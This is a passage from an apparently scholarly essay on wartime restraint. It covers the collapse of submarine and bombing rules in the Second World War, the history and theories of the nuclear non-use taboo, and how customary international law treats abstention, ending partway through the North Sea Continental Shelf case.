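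The United States abandoned the rule much faster. Since the country's founding, its governments had defended the freedom of merchant ships to cross the oceans. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered the navy to "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, gives this wording and time. Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, had already given a similar order about two hours after the first Japanese strike, without consulting anyone, according to another review published by the Naval Submarine League. Stark had met the president briefly, but there is no evidence that they discussed the policy.

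Such speed was possible because naval officers had already considered the change. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits Holwitt with refuting the common view that Pearl Harbor alone caused the change. Japan was an island empire that depended on imports, and American planners saw the same opportunity there that Germany saw in Britain. The order was not a reprisal for any Japanese submarine campaign against American trade.

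### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war, an international tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz for, among other charges, waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 protocol, according to the judgment on PHDN. The judges did not find him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had ordered its merchant ships to carry arms, report submarines and ram them. They did find that sinking neutral ships in declared zones broke the protocol, because the governments that negotiated the interwar rules knew both sides had used such zones in the First World War and had made no exception for them.

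The judges also considered the treatment of survivors. In 1942 a U-boat torpedoed the *Laconia*, then discovered that Italian prisoners of war were aboard and broadcast a request for others to respect the rescue. After an Allied aircraft attacked the U-boat, Dönitz ordered submarines not to attempt rescues, according to *Karl Doenitz* in the online encyclopedia Citizendium. The tribunal did not find proof that he had ordered anyone to kill survivors, but it severely censured his orders for their ambiguity. His lawyer argued that the submarine's safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be so, but held that under the protocol a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope", in the words of the judgment on PHDN.

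The judges nevertheless disregarded these breaches when they sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison for other crimes. Britain had announced in May 1940 that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, stated in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

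His lawyer had asked for Nimitz's evidence to argue that both navies had read the London agreement in the same way and that German conduct had therefore been legal, not that American violations excused German ones. The judges rejected this reading and found violations, but they declined to punish one side for what the other had also done. The rule remained law but became a much weaker deterrent. A later paper published by the Naval Submarine League treats an American order for unrestricted submarine warfare against China as a real possibility. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* considers whether modern war at sea has changed a submarine's duty to rescue survivors.

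### Promises about bombing

Governments had never agreed on a bombing rule as precise as the one for submarines. In 1907 they forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", but the combatants bombed each other's cities in the First World War, and German raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. In 1923 negotiators at The Hague drafted fuller rules, which governments never adopted. The draft banned bombing to terrorise civilians, and banned attacks on military targets that aircraft could hit only by bombing civilians indiscriminately. It allowed aircraft to bomb a town close to the fighting on land if the troops there seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians and called for attackers to aim at identifiable military targets and avoid harming people nearby through negligence.

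On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt (1939), in telegram *740.00116 European War 1939/19a*, asked the British, French, Italian, German and Polish governments to declare publicly that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on the understanding that their opponents would do the same. France agreed the same day but reserved the right to act as it saw fit if the enemy broke the restrictions (Bullitt, 1939, *740.00116 European War 1939/4*). Hitler replied that he agreed unconditionally, but then called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that enemy air forces follow the same rule, according to the text that Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, read to the Lords and Hansard printed. Each government would decide for itself whether the other side had broken the agreement.

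German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times that day, a British minister later told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 December 1943*, 1943). Germany argued that the old rule on undefended towns did not protect Warsaw because the city had defences. A German communiqué that Kirk (1939) cabled to Washington in *740.00116 European War 1939/52* justified attacks on other Polish towns by accusing the authorities there of urging civilians to fight. Roosevelt said he was "deeply shocked" in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939).

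Britain did not respond by bombing German cities, although Halifax thought the German pledge covered every front. British aircraft dropped leaflets instead. Hitler ordered his forces not to provoke an air war with Britain, which had a bomber force and could retaliate, whereas Poland had almost no means of doing so. The restraint between Britain and Germany in that first winter seems to have depended more on this ability to retaliate than on any promise to Roosevelt.

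British politicians could already see how the restraint might fail. Lord Mottistone repeated a colleague's warning about a "slippery slope" from a little factory in a little town to the destruction of both capitals. Strabolgi could name only one German military target that aircraft could attack without danger to civilians, the fortified island of Heligoland. Under instructions that the British Embassy, Washington (1939) passed on that month, troops billeted in a town were unquestionably a military objective, but commanders had to judge whether bombing them would put civilians at a risk out of all proportion to the target's importance.

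### The escalation of 1940

| 1940 | What happened | Accident, reprisal or policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Germany bombs Rotterdam during its invasion of the Netherlands | Policy, in support of the army, with a failed recall |
| From 15 May | Britain bombs oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities | Policy, with Rotterdam as the occasion |
| Summer | Germany raids Britain under orders to hit military and industrial targets | Partly reprisal, then policy |
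| 24 August | German bombers lose their way and hit central London | Accident |
| 25 August | Britain bombs Berlin | Reprisal |
| From 7 September | Germany begins the Blitz | Policy, presented as reprisal |

Rotterdam is the hardest of these events to classify. German commanders tried to call off the raid because the city was negotiating its surrender, but part of the force missed the signal. About 1,000 people died, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Scharre and Lamberth say that the attack changed British calculations. It probably affected when Britain began bombing German industry more than why, since the Royal Air Force had spent years preparing to do so. British crews officially aimed at military targets, but they missed by so much that they were in effect bombing cities.

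In the summer of 1940, German orders still told crews to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and only Hitler could order "terror attacks" in reprisal. Then German bombers that had lost their way hit London, Britain struck Berlin the next night, and Hitler promised in a speech to eradicate British cities. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and emotion led the two sides into this kind of war, rather than a sudden decision by either that it was in its interest. That is a fair account of August 1940, but it does not explain why Britain kept bombing cities. In February 1942, a British directive deliberately made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target.

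### Why these rules failed while the ban on gas held

In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) compares gas, submarines and bombing because the same governments, in the same war, kept the limit on gas and broke the other two. The article tests the idea that strong international norms produce restraint. It measures strength by how specific a norm is, how well it has lasted and how widely governments accept it. The bombing rules were weak by all these measures, so their failure fits the idea. The submarine rule was detailed, governments had reaffirmed it three years before the war, and all the main naval powers had accepted it. If strength were enough to produce restraint, this rule should have held about as well as the ban on gas, but governments broke it.

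A defender of norms could reply that a precise rule may still be hard to apply. Scharre and Lamberth emphasise simplicity, and "no gas" was simpler than the submarine rule, which required a commander to know whether a ship was armed, whether it would resist and whether its lifeboats could reach land. This reply preserves part of the argument from norms, but it also means that a treaty's wording is a poor guide to its strength.

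Military advantage explains the submarine war well. Britain depended on imports, and it could not retaliate in kind because its blockade had already driven most German merchant ships from the oceans. City bombing is harder to explain this way, because both sides could retaliate, both feared retaliation, and the raids of 1940 brought neither side close to victory. Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for the restraint with gas, but it did not prevent the Blitz.

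Legro's explanation, as with gas, is organisational culture. German U-boat officers had prepared for a war on trade, while the Royal Navy saw submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and kept its own within the rules for longer. In the air, the Royal Air Force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe had trained chiefly to support the army. Germany was therefore the first to break the rules at sea, and between the two countries, Britain was the first to bomb industrial targets inside the other's cities. Neither the strength of the norms nor military advantage predicts that difference. Few officers in either country had built their plans around gas, so there was less internal pressure to use it.

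The American order of December 1941 fits this theory poorly. American submariners had trained mainly to attack warships, and their country had a long tradition of defending merchant shipping, yet the navy dropped the rule in an afternoon. Culture seems to best explain who broke a rule first, while advantage and retaliation are enough to explain why others followed.

### Cost, ambiguity and disputed facts

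The ban on gas was easier to obey than the rules on submarines and bombing. An army that gave up gas still had its artillery, but a submarine that obeyed the London rule had to let most of its targets go, and an air force that took the pledges of 1939 literally would have had little to bomb. Leaders could also keep gas in depots under central control, whereas a captain at sea or a bomber crew lost in the dark decided whether to sink a ship or drop a bomb.

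It was rarely clear whether an attack had broken the rules. A ship might have lost its protection by sailing in convoy, and a bomb that hit a house might have been meant for the railway behind it. Some of the confusion was deliberate. According to the transcript at Harvard Law School, Dönitz's lawyer told the tribunal that Germany had disguised the cause of some sinkings so that the enemy would not know which weapon was responsible, and he defended this as a fair deception in war.

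No neutral body could establish what had happened. German propaganda accused Britain of sinking the *Athenia* itself, and only at Nuremberg was it publicly established that a German submarine had done it. Impartial inquiries might have settled that question within weeks and corrected the reported death toll at Rotterdam. An inquiry would have been too slow to help much after bombs fell on London on 24 August, because British aircraft bombed Berlin the following night.

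## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although many of the people who ran American strategy in the 1950s expected such weapons to become ordinary. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes several of them. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, accepted "the ultimate inevitability" that tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for battlefields, would gain conventional status. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them".

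Past experience suggested that the atomic bomb would come to be accepted, since militaries had come to treat the submarine and the bomber as normal weapons. Poison gas was the main exception. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists in Chicago, arguing against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, suggested that public opinion might one day rule out its use as it had ruled out gas. American officials feared that comparison, and when reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department worked hard to play them down.

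At first the public saw little resemblance between atomic bombs and poison gas, and about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the two bombings shortly after the war. President Truman was less comfortable with using them. On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs from Japan, he halted further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later refused to transfer the bombs from civilian custody to the armed forces, although he also began an enormous nuclear build-up.

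In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic bombs with lethal chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who had drafted an early version of the phrase, later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons.

### Korea

The first serious occasion for using the bomb again came in Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and when China entered the war that November, American forces faced possible defeat. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but had little ability to strike the United States. Fear of nuclear retaliation therefore explains little of why the United States did not use the bomb.

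In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) uses American archives to reconstruct decisions not to use nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs gave military reasons for holding back. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Officials also worried about opinion abroad. A State Department officer warned in November 1950 that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, the world would react very differently, because the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Diplomats at the United Nations reported complaints that Americans would use such a weapon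 on Asians but not on Europeans.

Officers who opposed using the bomb in Korea tended to find no suitable targets there, unlike those who favoured it. Tannenwald takes this as a sign that reluctance influenced supposedly technical judgements, though some officers may have opposed using the bomb because they saw no targets. Using it would also have been difficult in practice. In March 1951 researchers working with the American command reported many large targets but found that hardly any troops had trained for atomic warfare. An exercise that autumn confirmed that it was hard to locate massed enemy soldiers in time for a bomber to reach them. Tannenwald attributes some of this unreadiness to Truman's dislike of the weapon, much as Price argues that the ban on gas helped to keep German forces unprepared.

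Truman's restraint had limits. In April 1951 Washington authorised General Matthew Ridgway to use atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. Ridgway later called their use, except in retaliation or to save the homeland, "the ultimate in immorality", and Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. The documents from 1950 are stronger evidence than these later statements, and they mostly record worry about what other people would think.

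### Eisenhower, Dulles and the "tabu"

Atomic bombs were no longer scarce when Eisenhower took office in January 1953. The American stockpile grew from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. Eisenhower wanted to end the war in Korea and thought atomic weapons might do it cheaply. The National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. At a meeting on 31 March, he agreed with Dulles that "the tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted at the same meeting that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the current state of world opinion.

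This is the best evidence that more than military calculation held leaders back. The two men resented the constraint and were speaking privately to their own advisers, so they had no motive to invent it. Their words show that they believed other people held the norm, though they plainly did not hold it themselves.

They also did not intend to respect the taboo indefinitely. In May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks failed. General J. Lawton Collins explained that American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them in the open with atomic weapons. Within weeks China accepted terms. Historians dispute whether American nuclear threats contributed much to that decision. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and allowed time for other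 things to happen, which seems about right. It is impossible to know whether the taboo would have survived another year of war.

After Korea, the administration tried through policy to make nuclear weapons ordinary. In October 1953 it decided to treat them in wartime "as available for use as other munitions", and in December 1954 NATO endorsed using them first if Soviet conventional forces attacked. In 1954 officials discussed dropping a few small atomic bombs to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to McGeorge Bundy, who later became national security adviser and wrote a history of these decisions, Dulles and Radford hoped this would also make such bombs internationally acceptable. But Britain refused to join any intervention, and the garrison fell.

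In March 1955, during a crisis over islands that the Chinese Nationalists held just off the mainland, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". China did not invade Taiwan, so he never had to decide whether to use them. Crises like this one added years to the record of non-use without testing it very hard.

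Dulles campaigned against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. He argued in 1957 that new designs could confine blast and radiation to chosen targets. That May he told the National Security Council that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought using such weapons was wrong on religious grounds, and that the United States could not disregard such opinion. The campaign had failed by 1958, when Eisenhower estimated that up to two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his nuclear policy.

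By then the Soviet Union was acquiring the means to destroy American cities. Fear of retaliation is enough to explain why neither side fired in the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and Tannenwald does not dispute this. Wars against countries without nuclear weapons are more revealing.

### Vietnam

The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote later that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly killing fewer people than the war did. He said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use them.

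Officials feared a wider war with China. In a February 1965 memorandum, George Ball, the acting secretary of state, warned Johnson that nuclear attacks on the Chinese would create almost irresistible pressure for Soviet involvement. He also warned that they would expose the United States to the charge that it used such weapons only on non-whites, but did not say which reason mattered more.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. At a conference in 1997 he insisted that world opinion had played no part in the decision not to use them in Vietnam, and that using them was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald doubts his claim about world opinion. McNamara had a reputation to repair by 1997, but some documents from the 1960s support his account of the general attitude.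 The last option on a White House list of military options from September 1967 was to devastate part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, which the list described as "virtually unthinkable". When General William Westmoreland set up a secret group early in 1968 to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak.

There was also a military case against using nuclear weapons. In 1967 Freeman Dyson and three other scientists reported to the Pentagon that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam if only the United States used them. They warned that if the other side obtained some, crowded American bases would be excellent targets. McNamara had both military and moral reasons not to use nuclear weapons, so we can't tell what he would have done if the two had conflicted.

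Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald doubts he would have held back if he could have used the weapons in secret. This is plausible but hard to prove, because much of the evidence for the nuclear part of the plan comes from the journalist Seymour Hersh. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis.

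### The Gulf War of 1991

American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons during the 1991 war with Iraq. Tannenwald argues that the desert suited small nuclear weapons, which could have hit massed troops far from any city. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the secretary of defense, "Let's not even think about nukes." But Powell also had the option studied, and wrote in his memoirs that it would have taken a considerable number of weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division spread across the desert.

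In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with gas. His secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately let the Iraqis think the United States might use them. Fear of retaliation may have kept Iraq from using gas in that war, but the nuclear part of the threat was a bluff.

John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly dismissed the nuclear option with "we just don't do things like that". Tannenwald sees this as a change since 1953, because leaders now spoke of the restraint as their own rather than something the world imposed on them. However, the remark is second-hand, and the coalition was winning without nuclear weapons, so it gave up very little by not using them. Tannenwald also argues that because the stigma attached only to nuclear weapons, few people objected to fuel-air explosives with blasts that officials compared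 to a small nuclear weapon's, or to the destruction of Iraq's power and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths from disease.

### Prudence, tradition or taboo

The simplest explanation of this history is deterrence and prudence. Governments have held back because they feared retaliation or a wider war, because the weapons were poorly suited to the military task, or because using them would encourage others to acquire and use their own. This explanation does not depend on anyone thinking that nuclear use is wrong.

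The economist Thomas Schelling preferred to call non-use a tradition. By about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so size no longer separated the two kinds. Schelling argued that the line between them works as a focal point, whereas a limit based on yield or type of target would offer no obvious place to stop. Each year without nuclear use makes the line more conspicuous and gives governments more to lose by crossing it. Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had "loosed the atom" for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took this to mean that the United States had built up an investment in non-use that any president would hesitate to throw away.

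Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed as people came to regard any first use of nuclear weapons as illegitimate. In her view, leaders who share this belief rule the weapons out, while those who don't, such as Eisenhower and Nixon, count other people's condemnation as a reason against using them. She claims that the overall pattern of non-use can't be explained without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains every decision.

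The three accounts predict different things.

| | What officials discuss in private | A small weapon, a remote military target, no risk of retaliation | After one state breaks the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and prudence | Retaliation, escalation, targets and stockpiles | They use it if it works better than the alternatives | Others judge by how well it worked and what it cost |
| Schelling's tradition | Precedent, and where the next limit would be | They hold back to preserve the line | The line may quickly lose its force |
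| Tannenwald's taboo | Right and wrong, national character, other people's condemnation | They hold back because any nuclear use is illegitimate | Others condemn the act, and the norm may survive |

The private record contains everything in the first column, sometimes in a single memorandum. A sceptic can also fairly describe Eisenhower as a prudent leader who weighed foreign outrage as one more drawback, but that outrage existed only because many people abroad thought the bomb was different from other weapons. Some of them had selfish reasons for thinking so, since Europeans expected any nuclear war to be fought where they lived.

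Evidence for the second column is scarcer. One example comes from the memoirs of Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. In 1965 he told State Department planners about hypothetical devices that would use a nuclear explosion to propel conventional weapons, so that the enemy would suffer only conventional effects. The planners rejected all of them, even a version in which the explosion would take place inside the United States, because they considered a nuclear explosion in war unacceptable wherever it happened. Cohen was an enthusiast with a grievance, but his story fits the tradition and the taboo much better than a concern with damage.

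The same argument took place in public in 1977 and 1978 over the neutron bomb, a small weapon that released more radiation and less blast. Opponents said it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and President Carter shelved it after large protests.

There is no evidence for the last column. The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers the term "tradition" to "taboo", partly because a tradition is easier to disrupt. Tannenwald replies that the world could treat a nuclear attack by terrorists or an outcast government as an aberration and become more horrified by nuclear weapons than before. But Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives countless violations. A nuclear attack would be impossible to hide, and the society of states is small and has few ways to limit the effect of a bad example. Schelling thought that a second use might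 have renewed the horror of Hiroshima or might have shown that the weapons were useful, and he did not claim to know which.

### Who made the weapon illegitimate

Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the taboo grew. Protest movements and international organisations pressed governments to change. Rival states tried to discredit weapons that gave their opponents an advantage. Some leaders held back out of conscience or because they doubted the weapons were useful. Finally, repeated non-use, whatever the reason for it, became a convention and then an obligation. This last pathway is close to Schelling's argument, so the two accounts partly overlap.

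She puts most emphasis on the role of people who did not control nuclear weapons. In 1950 a communist-led peace organisation launched a petition in Stockholm to ban the bomb, which reportedly collected 500 million signatures. From 1954, fear of fallout from hydrogen bomb tests drew scientists, churches and students into a much broader movement. By the middle of that decade most Americans told pollsters they opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did. From 1961 the non-aligned states used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions against any use of nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies voted against them, and international lawyers still disagree about whether all use is illegal.

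The United States gradually became less resistant to limits on its use of nuclear weapons. It accepted its first legal limit when it joined the arrangements for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though it never gave up the option of using them first to defend its allies.

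Finnemore and Sikkink's model, in which campaigners win over a critical mass of states, partly fits this history, but the states that mattered most never joined. A realist might add that the Soviet Union, with its larger conventional army, had obvious reasons to stigmatise the weapons NATO relied on. Tannenwald accepts this and argues that Soviet propaganda worked only because so many people outside the communist bloc already agreed with it.

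The claim that weaker actors built the taboo despite American opposition fits the Dulles years well but the taboo's beginnings less well. Truman treated the bomb as different from other weapons, and declined to use it in Korea, before the mass movement existed. In the 1960s McNamara also blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and had electronic locks put on existing ones. Tannenwald herself suggests that the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, which gives considerable weight to Truman's personal reaction to photographs of Hiroshima.

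### More accurate weapons

In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue that the debate over whether prudence or norms explain non-use groups together causes that can have opposite effects. They separate five mechanisms and apply each to newer nuclear weapons that combine low yield with high accuracy. The American B61-12 bomb, for example, has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within about five metres of its target. They cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older missiles, but might kill as few as 700 with accurate low-yield weapons.

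Small, accurate nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely if leaders are restrained by the destruction a nuclear war would cause, since these weapons would cause less of it. They make use less likely if restraint depends on believable threats, because an enemy can more easily imagine a president ordering a small strike than a huge one. Accuracy will matter little to someone who opposes all nuclear weapons, but someone who opposes them because they kill civilians may find that much of the objection no longer applies.

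Goddard and Larkin's fifth mechanism is contestation, the continuing argument over what a norm means and which norm applies. Campaigners who helped persuade 122 states to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 describe them as the most indiscriminate weapons ever made. Advocates of accurate nuclear weapons can answer that theirs do discriminate, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter did in 1983 in reply to American Catholic bishops who had condemned deterrence as a threat of mass slaughter. If people accept that argument, they may come to draw the moral line between accurate and inaccurate weapons instead of between nuclear and conventional ones.

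Someone who approves of a precise nuclear strike may therefore be applying the norm against killing civilians rather than ignoring norms. The argument also suggests that a campaign can weaken the old line against nuclear use while strengthening the moral language around it. Its weakness is that contestation is compatible with either outcome. Goddard and Larkin say they do not know which side will build the larger coalition, so their fifth mechanism is better at explaining change than predicting it.

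### What the public would accept

Since 2013 researchers have used survey experiments to test whether ordinary people share the taboo. Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The government could destroy it with a nuclear or a conventional strike, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version of the story, and the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance. When the two were equally effective, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. If respondents had considered nuclear weapons unthinkable, a better chance of success should not have changed their preferences so easily.

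In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harder test, modelled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can press on to Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. In a version where it would kill two million, 48 per cent preferred it. When the attack used conventional bombs and would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 per cent preferred it to the ground war.

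The last figure is the most useful for the dispute about a taboo. With the number of deaths held equal, calling the attack nuclear reduced support by about 11 points, slightly more than multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty did. This shows a real aversion to the weapon itself, but one far too small to stop a president who wanted public backing. The result agrees with the survey by Allison and colleagues.

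Sagan and Valentino, working with Janina Dill, later found similar patterns in Britain, France and Israel. People generally preferred conventional weapons, accepted nuclear ones when they worked better, and became less willing to accept them as expected civilian deaths rose. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery got a different result in 2020 when they reran the Iran experiment with added questions and different wording. They concluded that ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians significantly constrain American opinion. Other researchers have found that support for nuclear use falls when respondents hear about its disadvantages. A real crisis would bring many such arguments, so experiments that leave them out probably exaggerate support.

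### The people who decide

These surveys measure public opinion, but the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2018, Reid Pauly studied people closer to that decision, using declassified records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players worried about retaliation and about gaining a reputation as warmongers. Because nobody dies in a war game, players might be expected to act more recklessly than real leaders. Their caution suggests that restraint is stronger among people close to the decision than the surveys imply.

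Public opinion can still matter through what leaders believe about it. In 1953 Dulles worried about allies and neutral countries, whose citizens the American surveys don't cover. In 1969 Nixon changed course because of protesters, even though a majority might have approved of a nuclear strike afterward. If later presidents read the experiments and conclude that voters would support a nuclear strike, one of the restraints that held in both cases will weaken.

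### Russia and Ukraine

The Soviet Union lost a war in Afghanistan in the 1980s without using its nuclear weapons, and in 1982 it promised never to use them first. Russia withdrew the promise in 1993, after its conventional forces had decayed, and in 2000 it widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Kyiv. In November 2024 he approved a doctrine that treats an attack on Russia by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's backing as a joint attack by both.

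The threats have put pressure on the norm, but they have also prompted others to restate it. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Russia has kept making threats but has not carried them out, even when its army was retreating. Prudence could explain this, since a nuclear strike might have brought NATO into the war and might have achieved little against dispersed Ukrainian troops. Fear of losing Chinese and Indian goodwill could also explain it, which would mean that the norm was restraining Moscow as it once restrained Eisenhower. Without a Russian equivalent of the National Security Council minutes, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

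In a survey experiment published in 2023, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russian citizens about nuclear use in a conflict with NATO. Goddard and Larkin report that respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area. Such an explosion need not kill anybody, so concern for civilians cannot fully explain the answer, although fear of NATO's response could.

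## When practice counts as law: the 1996 World Court opinion on nuclear weapons

The UN General Assembly asked the World Court, formally the International Court of Justice (1996), whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Some governments argued that it never does, because the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 had become law. If they were right, the ban would bind the nuclear powers even though none of them had signed a treaty forbidding all nuclear use. The Court judged this claim by applying a precise test for when a habit has become an obligation.

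### Practice and opinio juris

Customary international law is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. It matters most for states that haven't joined a relevant treaty. For instance, the ban on using poison gas in war now binds even states that have joined neither the Geneva Protocol nor the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Court's Statute, the treaty under which it works, requires the judges to apply international custom "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Custom therefore requires both a general practice and its acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, calls for separate evidence of each. Even a widespread practice is only a usage if states don't regard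 it as a legal duty, and a belief about what the law should be doesn't count as custom without practice to support it.

These elements resemble Bicchieri's two expectations, that others follow a rule and that others think one ought to follow it. But the legal test is narrower. A government that holds back because using a weapon would be monstrous, or would outrage its allies, may well be following a norm. It shows *opinio juris* only if it thinks the law forbids the weapon's use.

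Practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be universal. Words count as well as physical acts, so a diplomatic protest can be practice. Conduct by campaigners, scientists and companies does not count, although it may prompt governments to act in ways that do count. The Stockholm petition against the bomb was therefore not practice, and a pause agreed by researchers or firms cannot create customary law unless states adopt it.

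Restraint is hard to assess because most inaction is not evidence of a legal norm. The International Law Commission counts inaction as practice only if a state consciously refrains from acting, and warns against assuming that it did. By this standard, if a country has no nuclear weapons, the fact that it hasn't used them is nearly worthless as evidence. Other states must also know about the conduct, so Eisenhower and Dulles's private talk of a nuclear "tabu" could not help to form custom while it stayed secret. Practice that goes against a state's interests is better evidence of a sense of duty than practice that serves them, so the easy restraint of the 1991 Gulf War would be weak evidence.

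Silence can count as acceptance when a state knew of a practice, could react and had reason to. If a country drills for oil under waters that its neighbour also claims, and the neighbour says nothing for twenty years, a court may conclude that the neighbour accepts the drilling as lawful. Silence from a landlocked country on another continent would be almost no evidence of acceptance.

### Lotus, North Sea and Nicaragua

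The rule that abstaining proves nothing by itself comes from a case about a shipping accident. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that only the country whose flag a ship flew could try its officers. Other countries rarely brought criminal charges after collisions, and France said this proved they had tacitly agreed not to.

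In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the World Court's predecessor, rejected the argument. Even if such prosecutions were rare, the court reasoned, this would show only that states had often abstained from them. Abstention would be evidence of custom only if states were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". France had not shown that they were, and there was some evidence against it, since states had not protested when foreign courts heard such cases involving their ships. The judges divided equally, and Turkey won on the president's casting vote.

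In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases (Germany / Denmark; Germany / Netherlands)*, decided in 1969, the International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to what states had actually done. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed between themselves and Germany by equidistance, drawing each boundary equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. This would have left Germany with a small share, because its coast curves inward. A 1958 convention prescribed the method where neighbours had not agreed on a boundary and no special circumstances justified another line. Germany had not ratified the convention, but its opponents argued that equidistance had since become customary law and bound Germany anyway.

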